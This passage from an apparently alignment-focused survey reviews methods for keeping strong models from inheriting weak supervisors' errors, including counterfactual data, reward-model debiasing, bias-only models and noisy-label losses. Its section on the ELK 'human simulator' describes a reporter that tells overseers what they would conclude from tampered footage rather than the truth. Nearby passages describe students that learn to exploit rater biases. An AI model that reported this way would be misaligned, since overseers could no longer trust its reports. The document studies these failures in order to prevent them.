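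Some edits change the label but keep the cue. Replacing Canberra with Sydney in "The capital of Australia is definitely Canberra" makes the answer false, but it sounds just as confident. Other edits change only the cue. Replacing "is definitely" with "is, I think," removes the confident tone, but the answer is still true. Joshi and He (2021) note in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that label-changing edits help a model that reacts too little to relevant features, while label-preserving edits help one that reacts too much to irrelevant ones.

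The number of examples needed depends on whether the existing labels are right. If they are, the new examples agree with them, and a few may be enough. If they are wrong, there must be enough new examples to put the wrong labels in the minority. The credulous rater marked 200 of 250 confident false answers as correct, so a designer would have to add more than 150 such answers labeled "incorrect" before a student that follows the majority rejected them, which is a lot for a dataset of 1,000 answers.

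### Edits by crowd workers

The early evidence comes from language tasks and very old models. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed one of the "worst" scenes in a sports movie to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

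A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 80.0% of the original test reviews correctly, but only 51.0% of the edited ones. It had given weight to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which the editors had no reason to change. Training on the originals and the edits together raised its accuracy to 83.7% on the original test reviews and 87.3% on the edited ones. Training with the edits also helped BERT on Amazon reviews, where it scored 85.1%, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of unedited film reviews.

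For language inference, the workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs. Given the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. The edits removed the hypothesis cues. A hypothesis-only model trained and tested on edited pairs scored 34.2%, no better than always guessing the most common label.

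But removing a cue doesn't guarantee a better model. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and edited pairs and, for comparison, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Training on the combined set gave no advantage on MNLI. On a stress test that adds a negation to every hypothesis, models trained on it did worse than those trained on the ordinary pairs, and even worse than those trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone. The combined set was also less varied, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample.

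Joshi and He attribute the result to the narrow range of the edits. Suppose workers flip every label by changing the verb, for example from "eating" to "drinking". Each original and its edit then differ only in the verb and the label, so a model learns that only verbs matter. It may then ignore the difference between "two children" and "three children", which it could have learned from ordinary data. Joshi and He prove that, for a linear model, editing too small a share of the useful features can be worse than adding no edits.

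Sorting the crowd workers' edits by type showed the same pattern. RoBERTa trained on edits that insert words scored 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% when trained on ordinary pairs. On edits that add or remove a negation, the insertion-trained model scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary pairs. Among training sets of the same size, those that covered more types of edit gave higher accuracy on MNLI.

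The workers' habits also shaped their edits, which strengthened two of the old cues they had been asked to break. Hypotheses containing a negation were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the originals, and pairs with high word overlap were more often entailments.

A possible remedy is to have a language model write looser edits that change more of the text. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) did this for sentiment classification and in some settings got better results than with hand-made edits.

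### Labels fixed by a grammatical rule

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) targeted one heuristic, word overlap. They took a hypothesis from MNLI as a new premise and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled these pairs non-entailment by rule, so they needed no human labellers. The label is occasionally wrong, since if a buyer met a seller, the seller also met the buyer, but these errors didn't lower accuracy on MNLI.

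Adding 405 of these pairs to 297,000 ordinary ones raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS from 28% to 71%. Tripling the number of added pairs raised it only to 73%. BERT also improved on constructions that the rule never produced, such as sentences with relative clauses, so it had learned more than the one pattern. But its accuracy on pairs where overlap gives the right answer fell from 96% to 77%.

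Min and colleagues compared their results with published scores for models trained alongside a bias-only model. The table gives accuracy on HANS as a percentage.

| Training | All pairs | Non-entailed, lexical overlap | Non-entailed, subsequence | Non-entailed, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57 | 28 | 5 | 13 |
| With 405 swapped pairs | 63 | 71 | 25 | 23 |
| Product of experts | 67 | 62 | 19 | 30 |
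| Learned-mixin with penalty | 69 | 77 | 45 | 60 |

The swapped pairs did better than the product of experts on the errors they were designed for. Learned-mixin did much better on the related heuristics, but its designers tuned the penalty on the test sets.

### Recombined responses

A rule that determines the label is harder to find in preference data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, use the fact that a response written for one prompt is usually a bad answer to another. They add responses from other prompts to each prompt, then label a response that belongs to the prompt as better than one that doesn't, and two that don't belong as a tie. Length, formatting and stock phrases then appear about equally often among winners and losers, without anyone having to list these features.

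The method starts from 700,000 comparisons and can produce 14 new ones for each. The researchers scored a random half of the new comparisons with an ordinary reward model and kept those where the model's probability was off by at least 0.2, which brought the training set to 2.4 million. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%.

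They also used DPO to train chat models on each reward model's choices. The length-adjusted win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, 48.3% with ODIN, which separates length from quality, and 52.5% with RRM. Leaving out the ties lowered RRM's result only to 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from comparisons between relevant and irrelevant responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which adds adversarial examples to the training data, also found RRM's recombination effective.

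I think Liu, Xiong and colleagues go too far when they argue that training on this data removes the influence of such artifacts altogether. The original comparisons stay in the training set with the raters' labels, and a flexible model can fit both sets of labels by rewarding a confident tone only when the response is on topic. The new labels concern relevance, so a false answer to the right question always beats a true answer to another one, and the labels contain no information about which of two relevant answers is true.

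### Appealing but wrong answers

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, target errors of this kind more directly. They looked for patterns in the mistakes of judge models, which are language models that choose the better of two responses. They kept a suspected bias only if most judges consistently did worse on further examples of it. This left six biases, including preferences for long answers, for specific details such as figures and citations, and for familiar facts over what the question asked.

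Asking GPT-4 for a wrong answer that showed a particular bias worked poorly, so the researchers made bad responses in two other ways:

- GPT-4 wrote a similar but different instruction and answered that instead. The good response came from a weaker model or an existing dataset, so it was on topic but often less polished.
- GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a specified flaw, such as a wrong fact or a missing part, and GPT-4 checked that it really was wrong.

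They discarded the pairs that two existing judges both got right. They then added the remaining 8,504 pairs to 268,000 human preferences and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on the combined data. This judge did better in every category of three general benchmarks than the same model trained on the human preferences alone.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the qualities that should matter rather than from biases. In its method, Crome, a language model lists qualities such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. Crome trains the reward model to prefer the better version. It also pairs the same responses with an unrelated question and labels them as ties, which discourages the reward model from responding to whatever else the rewriting changed.

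Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that compares two responses directly, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. Nearly all of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety and reasoning. Rewriting without any ties gave worse results.

Some of the gain may come from knowledge passed to the reward model by the model that writes and ranks these answers. When the open 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the main experiments used, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method adds something beyond the rewriting model's knowledge, but even Gemma 3 was three times the size of the reward model. In weak-to-strong training, the designer has no stronger model to write and rank the answers.

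### Ties between equally good responses

Another approach changes only the cue and declares the result a tie. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build on tie training, which Moya and others introduced earlier in 2026. A tie pairs two responses of equal quality that differ in an irrelevant feature, and each wins half the time. If m is the difference between the scores that the model gives them, the average loss is

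−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

and its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − ½. Suppose a confident tone adds 1.1 to an answer's score. A tie between a confident and a cautious version then has a slope of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, which pushes the bonus down. Once the bonus is gone, the slope is zero and the tie has no further effect.

Ties also avoid the over-correction that length-only models cause by capturing real quality along with the rater's bonus for length. A tie compares a long and a short answer of the same quality, so it corrects only for the bonus. If the student can recognise quality directly, a thorough answer keeps the advantage it deserves.

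A tie teaches the model nothing if the model already scores both options equally, so Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary comparisons and then select the ties with the largest score differences. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this is the best choice on average for a designer who sees only those differences. In their experiments, targeted selection needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance on the unwanted feature by the same amount.

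To make the ties, the designer needs a known transformation that changes the cue but keeps quality roughly the same. The score differences can show which of several suspected cues the model relies on most, but they can't reveal a cue that nobody thought to vary.

### Reweighting the existing comparisons

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweight existing comparisons instead of adding examples. They guide the reweighting with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in several styles. The right answer has the richer style on the Easy split, the wrong answer does on the Hard split, and the styles match on the Normal split.

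The method estimates how extra weight on each training comparison would change the expected loss on each split. This quantity is called the comparison's susceptibility. To measure it, the researchers sample many slightly different versions of the trained reward model and compute

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the comparison − average training loss)

If versions of the model that fit a given comparison well also do well on the Hard split, giving that comparison more weight should lower the Hard loss. The researchers then set a target of worse performance on Easy and better performance on Hard, solve for the weights that would produce it to a first approximation, and retrain.

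They applied this to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model. The figures are percentage accuracies, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| New weights, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| New weights, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

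The version with 15 targets treats each of five subject areas separately. With 3 targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. But accuracy on the Normal split fell slightly, so the model became no better at judging content. Both versions lost accuracy on RewardBench 2, which is the more independent check because the targets came from RM-Bench.

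The method doesn't need a description of the bias, but it does need a benchmark that has correct answers and exposes the bias. The people who built RM-Bench had already identified length and formatting as problems. Reweighting is also limited by the labels that exist. The credulous rater caught 50 of the 250 confident false answers, so each of those 50 labels would need more than four times the weight of each of the other 200 to outweigh them. If he had caught none, reweighting couldn't help because there would be no correct labels to give more weight.

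### Who labels the new examples

If the weak supervisor labels the new examples, his labels will repeat the same error. The credulous rater would accept most of the confident false answers that a designer added, so the student would keep accepting them too. Similarly, a rater who likes long answers would usually pick the longer of two equally good ones instead of calling a tie. Adding raters helps only if they don't share the bias, which is also the condition in Ng and colleagues' theorem about unnamed biases.

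When an example's construction determines its label, the supervisor doesn't have to label it, but the designer has to know what to construct. For example, swapping subject and object is useful only to a designer who suspects that the model ignores word order. RRM and Crome don't require a list of unwanted cues. But RRM tests little besides relevance, and Crome relies on a model that can identify what makes an answer good.

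Damaging an answer is easier than checking one. Changing a date in a historical summary almost always makes it worse, even if whoever changes it couldn't have verified the rest. A weak supervisor could therefore produce correctly ordered pairs on subjects he doesn't fully understand. But the student would learn to notice planted errors, which may look quite different from the mistakes that a capable model makes and a rater misses.

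### Cost and coverage compared with a bias-only model

A bias-only model is usually cheaper than counterfactual examples because it learns from labels the designer already has, and the main expense is training one small model. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778 on edits and checks, and their workers took four or five minutes per edit. Language models have since made the writing much cheaper, but someone still has to check the labels. RRM's labels cost nothing, but its training set is more than three times as large.

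A bias-only model also affects training on every example that contains its cue, whereas counterfactual examples teach the student only what their edits vary and whatever it generalises from them. But new examples with correct labels add information about the truth, which a bias-only model can't do.

Counterfactual examples can be combined with product-of-experts training. Suppose a rater accepts all 500 confident answers, of which 250 are false. A tone-only model predicts his labels perfectly, so the main model learns nothing about which answers are true. Now suppose we add 50 confident false answers labelled "incorrect". Under ordinary training, the student still gives confident false answers a probability of 250/300, or 0.83, and it would take more than 250 additions to bring this below 0.5. In a product of experts, a tone-only model trained on the enlarged dataset gives every confident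 answer a probability of 500/550, or 0.91. To fit the labels on the false answers, the main model must then contribute log-odds of 1.61 − 2.30 = −0.69, a probability of 0.33, so it rejects them. With unlimited training and a student that can distinguish the true answers from the false ones, 10 additions would give the same 0.33, although a real student would need enough examples to learn what they have in common.

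## Supervisor errors that the bias-only model misses

A bias-only model can remove only the errors it predicts. Suppose the supervisor who adds 1.1 to his log-odds for a confident tone also adds 0.9 when an answer cites sources, whether or not they support it. The designer knows about his weakness for tone but not about the one for citations. His log-odds of accepting an answer are

evidence + captured error + remaining error

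where the captured error is the tone bonus and the remaining error is the citation bonus. In a product of experts, a tone-only model that supplies exactly 1.1 accounts for the captured error. The main model then fits the labels best when its own log-odds equal the evidence plus the remaining error.

This example uses confident answers for which the evidence gives log-odds of −0.5, a 0.38 probability of being true. Half of them cite sources. The supervisor accepts 82% of those with citations and 65% of those without. The table compares three main models trained alongside the tone-only model.

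| Main model | Its probability, with citations | Its probability, without citations | Average loss of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only the evidence | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.599 |
| Cannot detect citations | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.582 |
| Detects citations | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.563 |

The designer wants the first model, but it has the highest loss. Learning the citation bonus lowers the loss by 0.036 per answer, or 36 over 1,000 such answers and 3,600 over 100,000. With enough data, a student that can predict the remaining error will therefore learn it.

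The student in the second row cannot detect which answers have citations, so it spreads the bonus over all the answers and still rejects every one. The student that can detect citations accepts the answers that have them, so its verdicts are worse.

### Enlarging the bias-only model

A designer might hope to catch unknown errors by giving the bias-only model more inputs or more capacity. The trouble is that it then starts to learn the evidence as well. Suppose some of the evidence is easy to assess, such as whether the answer addresses the question, and some is hard. Consider two confident answers with citations:

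- a false one, with easy evidence of 0.3 and hard evidence of −0.8
- a true one, with easy evidence of 1.0 and hard evidence of −0.4

The table shows the main model's probability for each answer, assuming that the bias-only model supplies exactly the terms listed.

| Bias-only model supplies | False answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Tone | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Tone and citations | 0.38 | 0.65 |
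| Tone, citations and easy evidence | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Everything the supervisor uses | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the third row gives the right verdict on both answers. We can't identify that row from the supervisor's labels, because the combined prediction fits them equally well in all five rows. A growing bias-only model would pass through the third row only if all of the supervisor's errors were easier to learn than any of the evidence. Some human errors are probably that easy to learn, but a mistake that takes expertise to describe is not.

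### The human simulator

A student that learns all of its supervisor's errors becomes what *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls a human simulator. It predicts what a person would say instead of reporting what its own information implies.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on their own answers. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

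Two kinds of reporter could result. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, so it reports the theft. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, so it answers that the diamond is safe. The two give the same answers when people judge correctly, but the human simulator has the lower loss when people are wrong because it reproduces their mistake.

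A partial error model makes little difference here. In the citation example, the main model can predict the supervisor's log-odds and subtract 1.1 when the tone is confident. This simulator with a correction is the third main model in the first table and has the lowest loss.

Even if the bias-only model captured every error in the training data, the main model could still learn to simulate the supervisor and subtract his known errors. It would then have the same loss as a model that judged the evidence. The two would differ only on answers that fooled the supervisor in some new way, for example with an invented chart. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to find one solution rather than another when both fit the data. Christiano and colleagues regard this as the more fundamental obstacle, and most of their report assumes that the labels contain no errors.

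They do discuss how much error would be tolerable. If training favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it should still do so when a few were wrong. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. They suggest several ways to get there:

- penalise an answer only if a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative
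- train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, so that he withholds judgment instead of giving a wrong label
- find the few examples that do most to favour the human simulator, then relabel or discard them

The last of these suits rare mistakes. A supervisor who wrongly accepts most false answers that are stated confidently makes far too many errors to treat as outliers. The critic seems more promising for him, provided that it detects the problem and he takes its criticism into account.

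The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which is to recognise a human simulator by its similarity to a model already known to predict human behaviour. That model would play much the same role as a bias-only model, and it raises the same difficulty, because an honest reporter also resembles it wherever people are right. Penalising similarity would therefore discourage some correct answers.

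### Errors that students copied

The students that Burns and colleagues trained often started learning the supervisor's errors within the first pass through the data. On reward modelling, stopping at peak true accuracy would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR. On the language tasks, stopping at peak true accuracy beat stopping at peak agreement with held-out weak labels by about 10 points. Weak labels are therefore a poor way to tell when a student has started learning the supervisor's errors.

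The larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than the smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, because larger models have more capacity to imitate the supervisor and nothing in the training discouraged imitation. They suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

I think this trend is weaker evidence against imitation than it looks. The language tasks have only two possible answers, so a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right. Larger students know more about the tasks, and that alone would make them agree less often with the supervisor's mistakes. The trend doesn't show that larger students are worse at predicting those mistakes.

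The experiments with artificial errors of equal frequency, in which PGR varied widely, test the mistakes more directly. The researchers flipped labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident, or where that model was most confident and correct. A designer who thought of prompt length could easily build a bias-only model for the errors on long or short prompts. The errors tied to the strong model's confidence are harder to capture, because they depend on which prompts are easy or difficult for such a model. The student may be able to represent that, but a small bias-only model probably can't.

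When every prompt included the weak supervisor's verdict, PGR fell almost to zero with plain training. Even with the confidence loss, it averaged only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. This is roughly what to expect from a student that can predict its supervisor perfectly. With a bias-only model for some other cue, such as prompt length, the student could still copy the verdict. A bias-only model that took the verdict as input would amount to using the supervisor as the bias expert.

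### Errors that a student can represent

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a theory of which errors a student inherits. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to fixed internal features. Only some of these features, which they call principal, affect predictions on new data. Their main result concerns the average squared difference between a student trained on weak labels and the same student trained on correct ones. With enough data, this is approximately

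‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

Here y is the vector of the n correct labels. P_w keeps the part of a vector that the supervisor's principal features can express, and P_s does the same for the student's. The supervisor's error is (I − P_w) y, and applying P_s keeps only the part of it that the student can represent.

In the example, the supervisor has one useful feature, whose variance is 60% true label and 40% unrelated signal. Its average squared error is 0.40, with 0.16 from underestimating the true signal and 0.24 from responding to the unrelated one. The student has a feature for the true label but none for the unrelated signal, so it inherits only the 0.16, even though it fits the supervisor's labels almost perfectly during training.

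If the student also has a second principal feature that tracks the unrelated signal, then by the same formula the student inherits the full 0.40. With correct labels, both students would be nearly perfect, so the extra feature does harm only because the labels are wrong. A student that understands people well may have many such features.

The researchers also derived a measure from the formula that requires no correct labels. When they fine-tuned Qwen-7B on labels from 28 smaller language models, the measure correlated strongly with the student's error on three datasets. Among the smaller supervisors, size was a much worse predictor of that error. These results support the theory beyond the linear case, although the measure predicts the student's overall error, not which mistakes the student copies.

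More labels don't necessarily help. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove that a linear student with the same capacity as its teacher outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of labels. The student learns too little of the task from too few labels, but inherits the teacher's error from too many. When the student is larger, extra labels help in some conditions and hurt in others. They also cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which too many teacher-labelled examples eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student had much more capacity than the teacher.

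The damage from a missed error also depends on the mix of examples, so an error that is minor in one dataset can be serious in another. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study supervisors that rely partly on a misleading cue, such as the pasture behind a cow. In their linear model, the student's features separate the animal from the background better than the supervisor's do. With enough weak labels, the student always improves on its supervisor if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both models' training data. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to improve however many labels it gets. Their experiments on image benchmarks supported the theory.

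### Similarity between supervisor and student

A student may also share its supervisor's mistakes before training begins. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more two models' predictions overlap than their accuracies would produce by chance, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion.

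Students gained less on tasks where they resembled their supervisor more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation came from the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. After controlling for that gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

They also examined the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student got right when trained on correct labels. Students trained on weak labels answered 71.9% of these correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so they repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%. Overall, the supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, students trained on weak labels 82.5%, and students trained on correct labels 86.3%, for a PGR of about 0.46.

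*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves, uses a related measure for label errors. It divides the covariance between label errors and the model's own errors by the variance of the model's errors. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, this equals the probability that a label is wrong where the model is wrong, minus the probability that it is wrong where the model is right. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and the model fails on 25% of examples. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, the measure is 0 and most labels are right even where the model fails. If 62% of labels are wrong where the model fails and 6% elsewhere, the error rate is still 20%, but the measure is 0.56 and training reinforces the model's mistakes.

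This affects plans to replace human supervisors with AI models. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If the supervisor and student already share a mistake, they may not disagree in a way that reveals it. Li and Cai prove that comparing several supervisors cannot reveal an error they all share.

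However, a student that never makes a person's mistakes itself might still predict them accurately, and so be able to imitate the person. Such a student would look like a good candidate for weak-to-strong training by Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, but it could also become a human simulator.

### Students that predict people well

The supervisors in these experiments were small models or artificial sources of error, not people. Burns and colleagues list this as an important limitation, because future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail.

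Recent models can already predict some human judgments well. *TellOnce* (2026), a paper on coding agents, tested a simulated user against records of five AI researchers. The simulated user had to predict whether a researcher would correct the agent at each of 790 points, and the researchers had made corrections at 357 of them. Its F1 score was 0.906, and it correctly predicted no correction at 94% of the other points. Together these figures imply that it caught about 317 of the 357 corrections. It was worse at identifying the preference behind a correction, which it recovered in 66.8% of cases. The test did not measure whether it could predict when people are mistaken, which a human simulator must also do.

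On the other side, *StudentSim* (2026), a paper on simulated learners, cites work showing that capable models are unreliable when prompted to act like someone with partial knowledge. The learners they simulate differ from real ones in how many problems they solve and in the kinds of errors they make. But this evidence is mostly about prompting. *StudentSim* instead trains each simulator on a real learner's records, and weak-to-strong training similarly fits the student to thousands of the supervisor's verdicts.

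The conflicting trends make sense if larger students are better both at the task, which helps them resist wrong labels, and at predicting the supervisor, which helps them copy those labels. The first effect seems to have outweighed the second when small models were the supervisors. The second should be stronger with human supervisors, so PGR measured with small models is probably too optimistic, though nobody yet knows by how much.

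A bias-only model may therefore work for one student and fail for its successor, even if the supervisor and his labels stay the same. In the citation example, the student that couldn't detect citations needed correcting only for tone. A more capable student can detect them, so the designer has to know about the citation bonus as well.

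## Noisy-label and debiasing methods tested on weak-to-strong benchmarks

Since 2023, several groups have tested ways to stop a strong student from copying a weak supervisor's errors. Almost none of these methods uses a bias-only model, because nobody knows beforehand which mistakes a small language model will make. Most come from research on noisy labels and adjust how much the student relies on the supervisor for each example.

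### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues got their best results on language tasks by training the student partly on its own predictions. If p is the student's probability for one of two classes, their confidence loss is

loss = (1 − α) · CE(p, weak label) + α · CE(p, rounded p)

CE is the cross-entropy, and rounded p is 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The two terms add up to ordinary training with a mixed target:

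target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · rounded p

Replacing part of each label with the model's own prediction is an older remedy for noisy labels, known as bootstrapping.

If the supervisor gives an answer a 0.7 probability of being correct and the student gives it 0.2, ordinary training has a slope of −0.5, which pulls the student up. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the target is 0.35 and the slope is only −0.15. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.175 and the slope is +0.025, so the student moves slightly away from the supervisor.

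Once α reaches 0.5, the weak label for an example can no longer directly reverse the student's prediction, because the target never falls on the opposite side of this threshold from that prediction, however sure the supervisor is. Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the weak labels had most of their influence early on. They also set the threshold so that half of each batch fell above it, because the two classes were about equally common. With a fixed threshold, a student could lower the second term by giving every example the same answer.

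With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 under ordinary training. Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with ordinary training.

Other methods worked best outside the language tasks. For chess, the researchers trained a chain of increasingly large students, each of which labelled the data for the next. They also call this bootstrapping. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to generate the text of the comparison data, without using the preferences.

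The confidence loss does not model the supervisor's errors. It works if the student's predictions are mostly right before the student has learned those errors. If the student learns to prefer confident answers early in training, the loss reinforces that preference too.

### Methods that didn't help in 2023

Burns and colleagues also tried many other methods, without tuning them fully:

- Generalised cross-entropy, which reduces the weight of labels that the student finds unlikely, was no better than ordinary cross-entropy.
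- Random noise added to the weak labels made students copy the supervisor less closely, especially early on, but didn't improve their final accuracy.
- Stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates, which all limit how far or how precisely a model can fit its data, brought no significant improvement.
- Training on only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate. It stopped helping when they were 70% to 80% accurate.
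- Directly penalising uncertain predictions helped linear probes, but in fine-tuning it generally did less well than the confidence loss.

The result for generalised cross-entropy is expected if the errors are systematic. A student that has learned the credulous rater's habits gives confident false answers a 0.8 probability of being correct. With q = 0.7, each of the rater's 200 wrong labels gets a weight of 0.86, while each of his 50 correct rejections gets only 0.32. The loss discounts random slips, which the student cannot predict, but reinforces mistakes that it can predict. This is also why Learning from Failure (Nam et al.) could use the loss to make a biased model more biased.

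Confidence thresholds have a different drawback, since they can remove useful examples along with the errors. The supervisor's confidence was well calibrated, so the labels that remained were more accurate, but they probably also came from easier examples. In a separate experiment with only correct labels and training sets of equal size, including harder examples generally improved accuracy.

### EleutherAI's replication

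In 2024, EleutherAI tested several of these ideas with open models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It used 25 language datasets but left out four on which every model was almost perfect. It calculated PGR from the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so its values aren't directly comparable with those based on accuracy.

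The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, it would win at least this often only about 1% of the time. But tests that also account for the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the loss tended to hurt more on the other five datasets than it helped on a typical one of the 16. EleutherAI calls the evidence weak. It also notes that Burns and colleagues saw little benefit for models of roughly these sizes, so the result doesn't contradict the large gains they found with much bigger students.

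In the other experiments, EleutherAI fitted probes to predict the weak labels from the student's internal activations. A probe has less capacity than the whole student, so EleutherAI hoped it would learn the task without learning the supervisor's peculiarities. One method dropped the 10% of labels that disagreed most with the probe, and another trained the student on the probe's labels instead of the supervisor's. Both methods did worse than ordinary training on many datasets and better on a few.

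Such a filter can backfire with the credulous rater. A probe that predicts his labels well gives confident false answers a 0.8 probability of being correct, so the labels that disagree with it most are his 50 correct rejections. Dropping 100 of his 1,000 labels would remove all 50 of these, along with 50 of his wrong labels. The student would then train on 150 confident false answers, all marked "correct".

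EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds did not consistently improve results. Under the assumptions of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, relabelling always leaves some error. An ideal method could do better, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

### Spurious correlations and the mix of examples

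The supervisor's errors can also come from an unwanted cue in its own training data. In the image dataset Waterbirds, for example, the background matches the type of bird in all but 5% of the training images. Liu and colleagues worked out how a student's error depends on the share of such minority examples in the supervisor's training data, *s*, and in the data that the supervisor labels for the student, *u*.

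The formulas are simplest if the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the student gets plenty of weak labels and the test data is balanced. Leaving out a factor common to both, the errors are

supervisor's error = d + r · (0.5 − s)²

student's error = 1 + r · (u − s)²

Here d is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the supervisor uses, and r measures how different the two groups look to the supervisor. The table uses d = 2 and r = 20.

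| Minority share, supervisor's data (s) | Minority share, student's data (u) | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 6.05 | 5.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 2.80 |

In the second row, balancing the student's data makes the student much worse because the supervisor's own data was unbalanced. Roughly speaking, the supervisor's errors cancel out over the mix of examples it trained on, so a student that sees the same mix can average them away. In the last row, the student does worse than its supervisor.

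The researchers found the same pattern on four image datasets, where they trained only the final classifier on top of pretrained vision models. As the minority share in the students' data rose, students gained more if the supervisor's data was balanced and less if it was unbalanced.

To improve the students after ordinary weak-to-strong training, the researchers kept the examples on which each student was most confident and retrained it on their weak labels, using generalised cross-entropy. They tested this in settings where either the supervisor's data or the student's data was balanced, but not both. The table shows the average relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training, in per cent.

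| Dataset | Unwanted cue | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 7.0 | 21.1 |
| BFFHQ | Gender or age of a face | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| BG-COCO | Indoor or outdoor scene | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet-9 | Background | 11.7 | – |

Accuracy improved in 67 of the 70 combinations of models, dataset and setting. The three exceptions all had a supervisor with unbalanced data and a student with balanced data.

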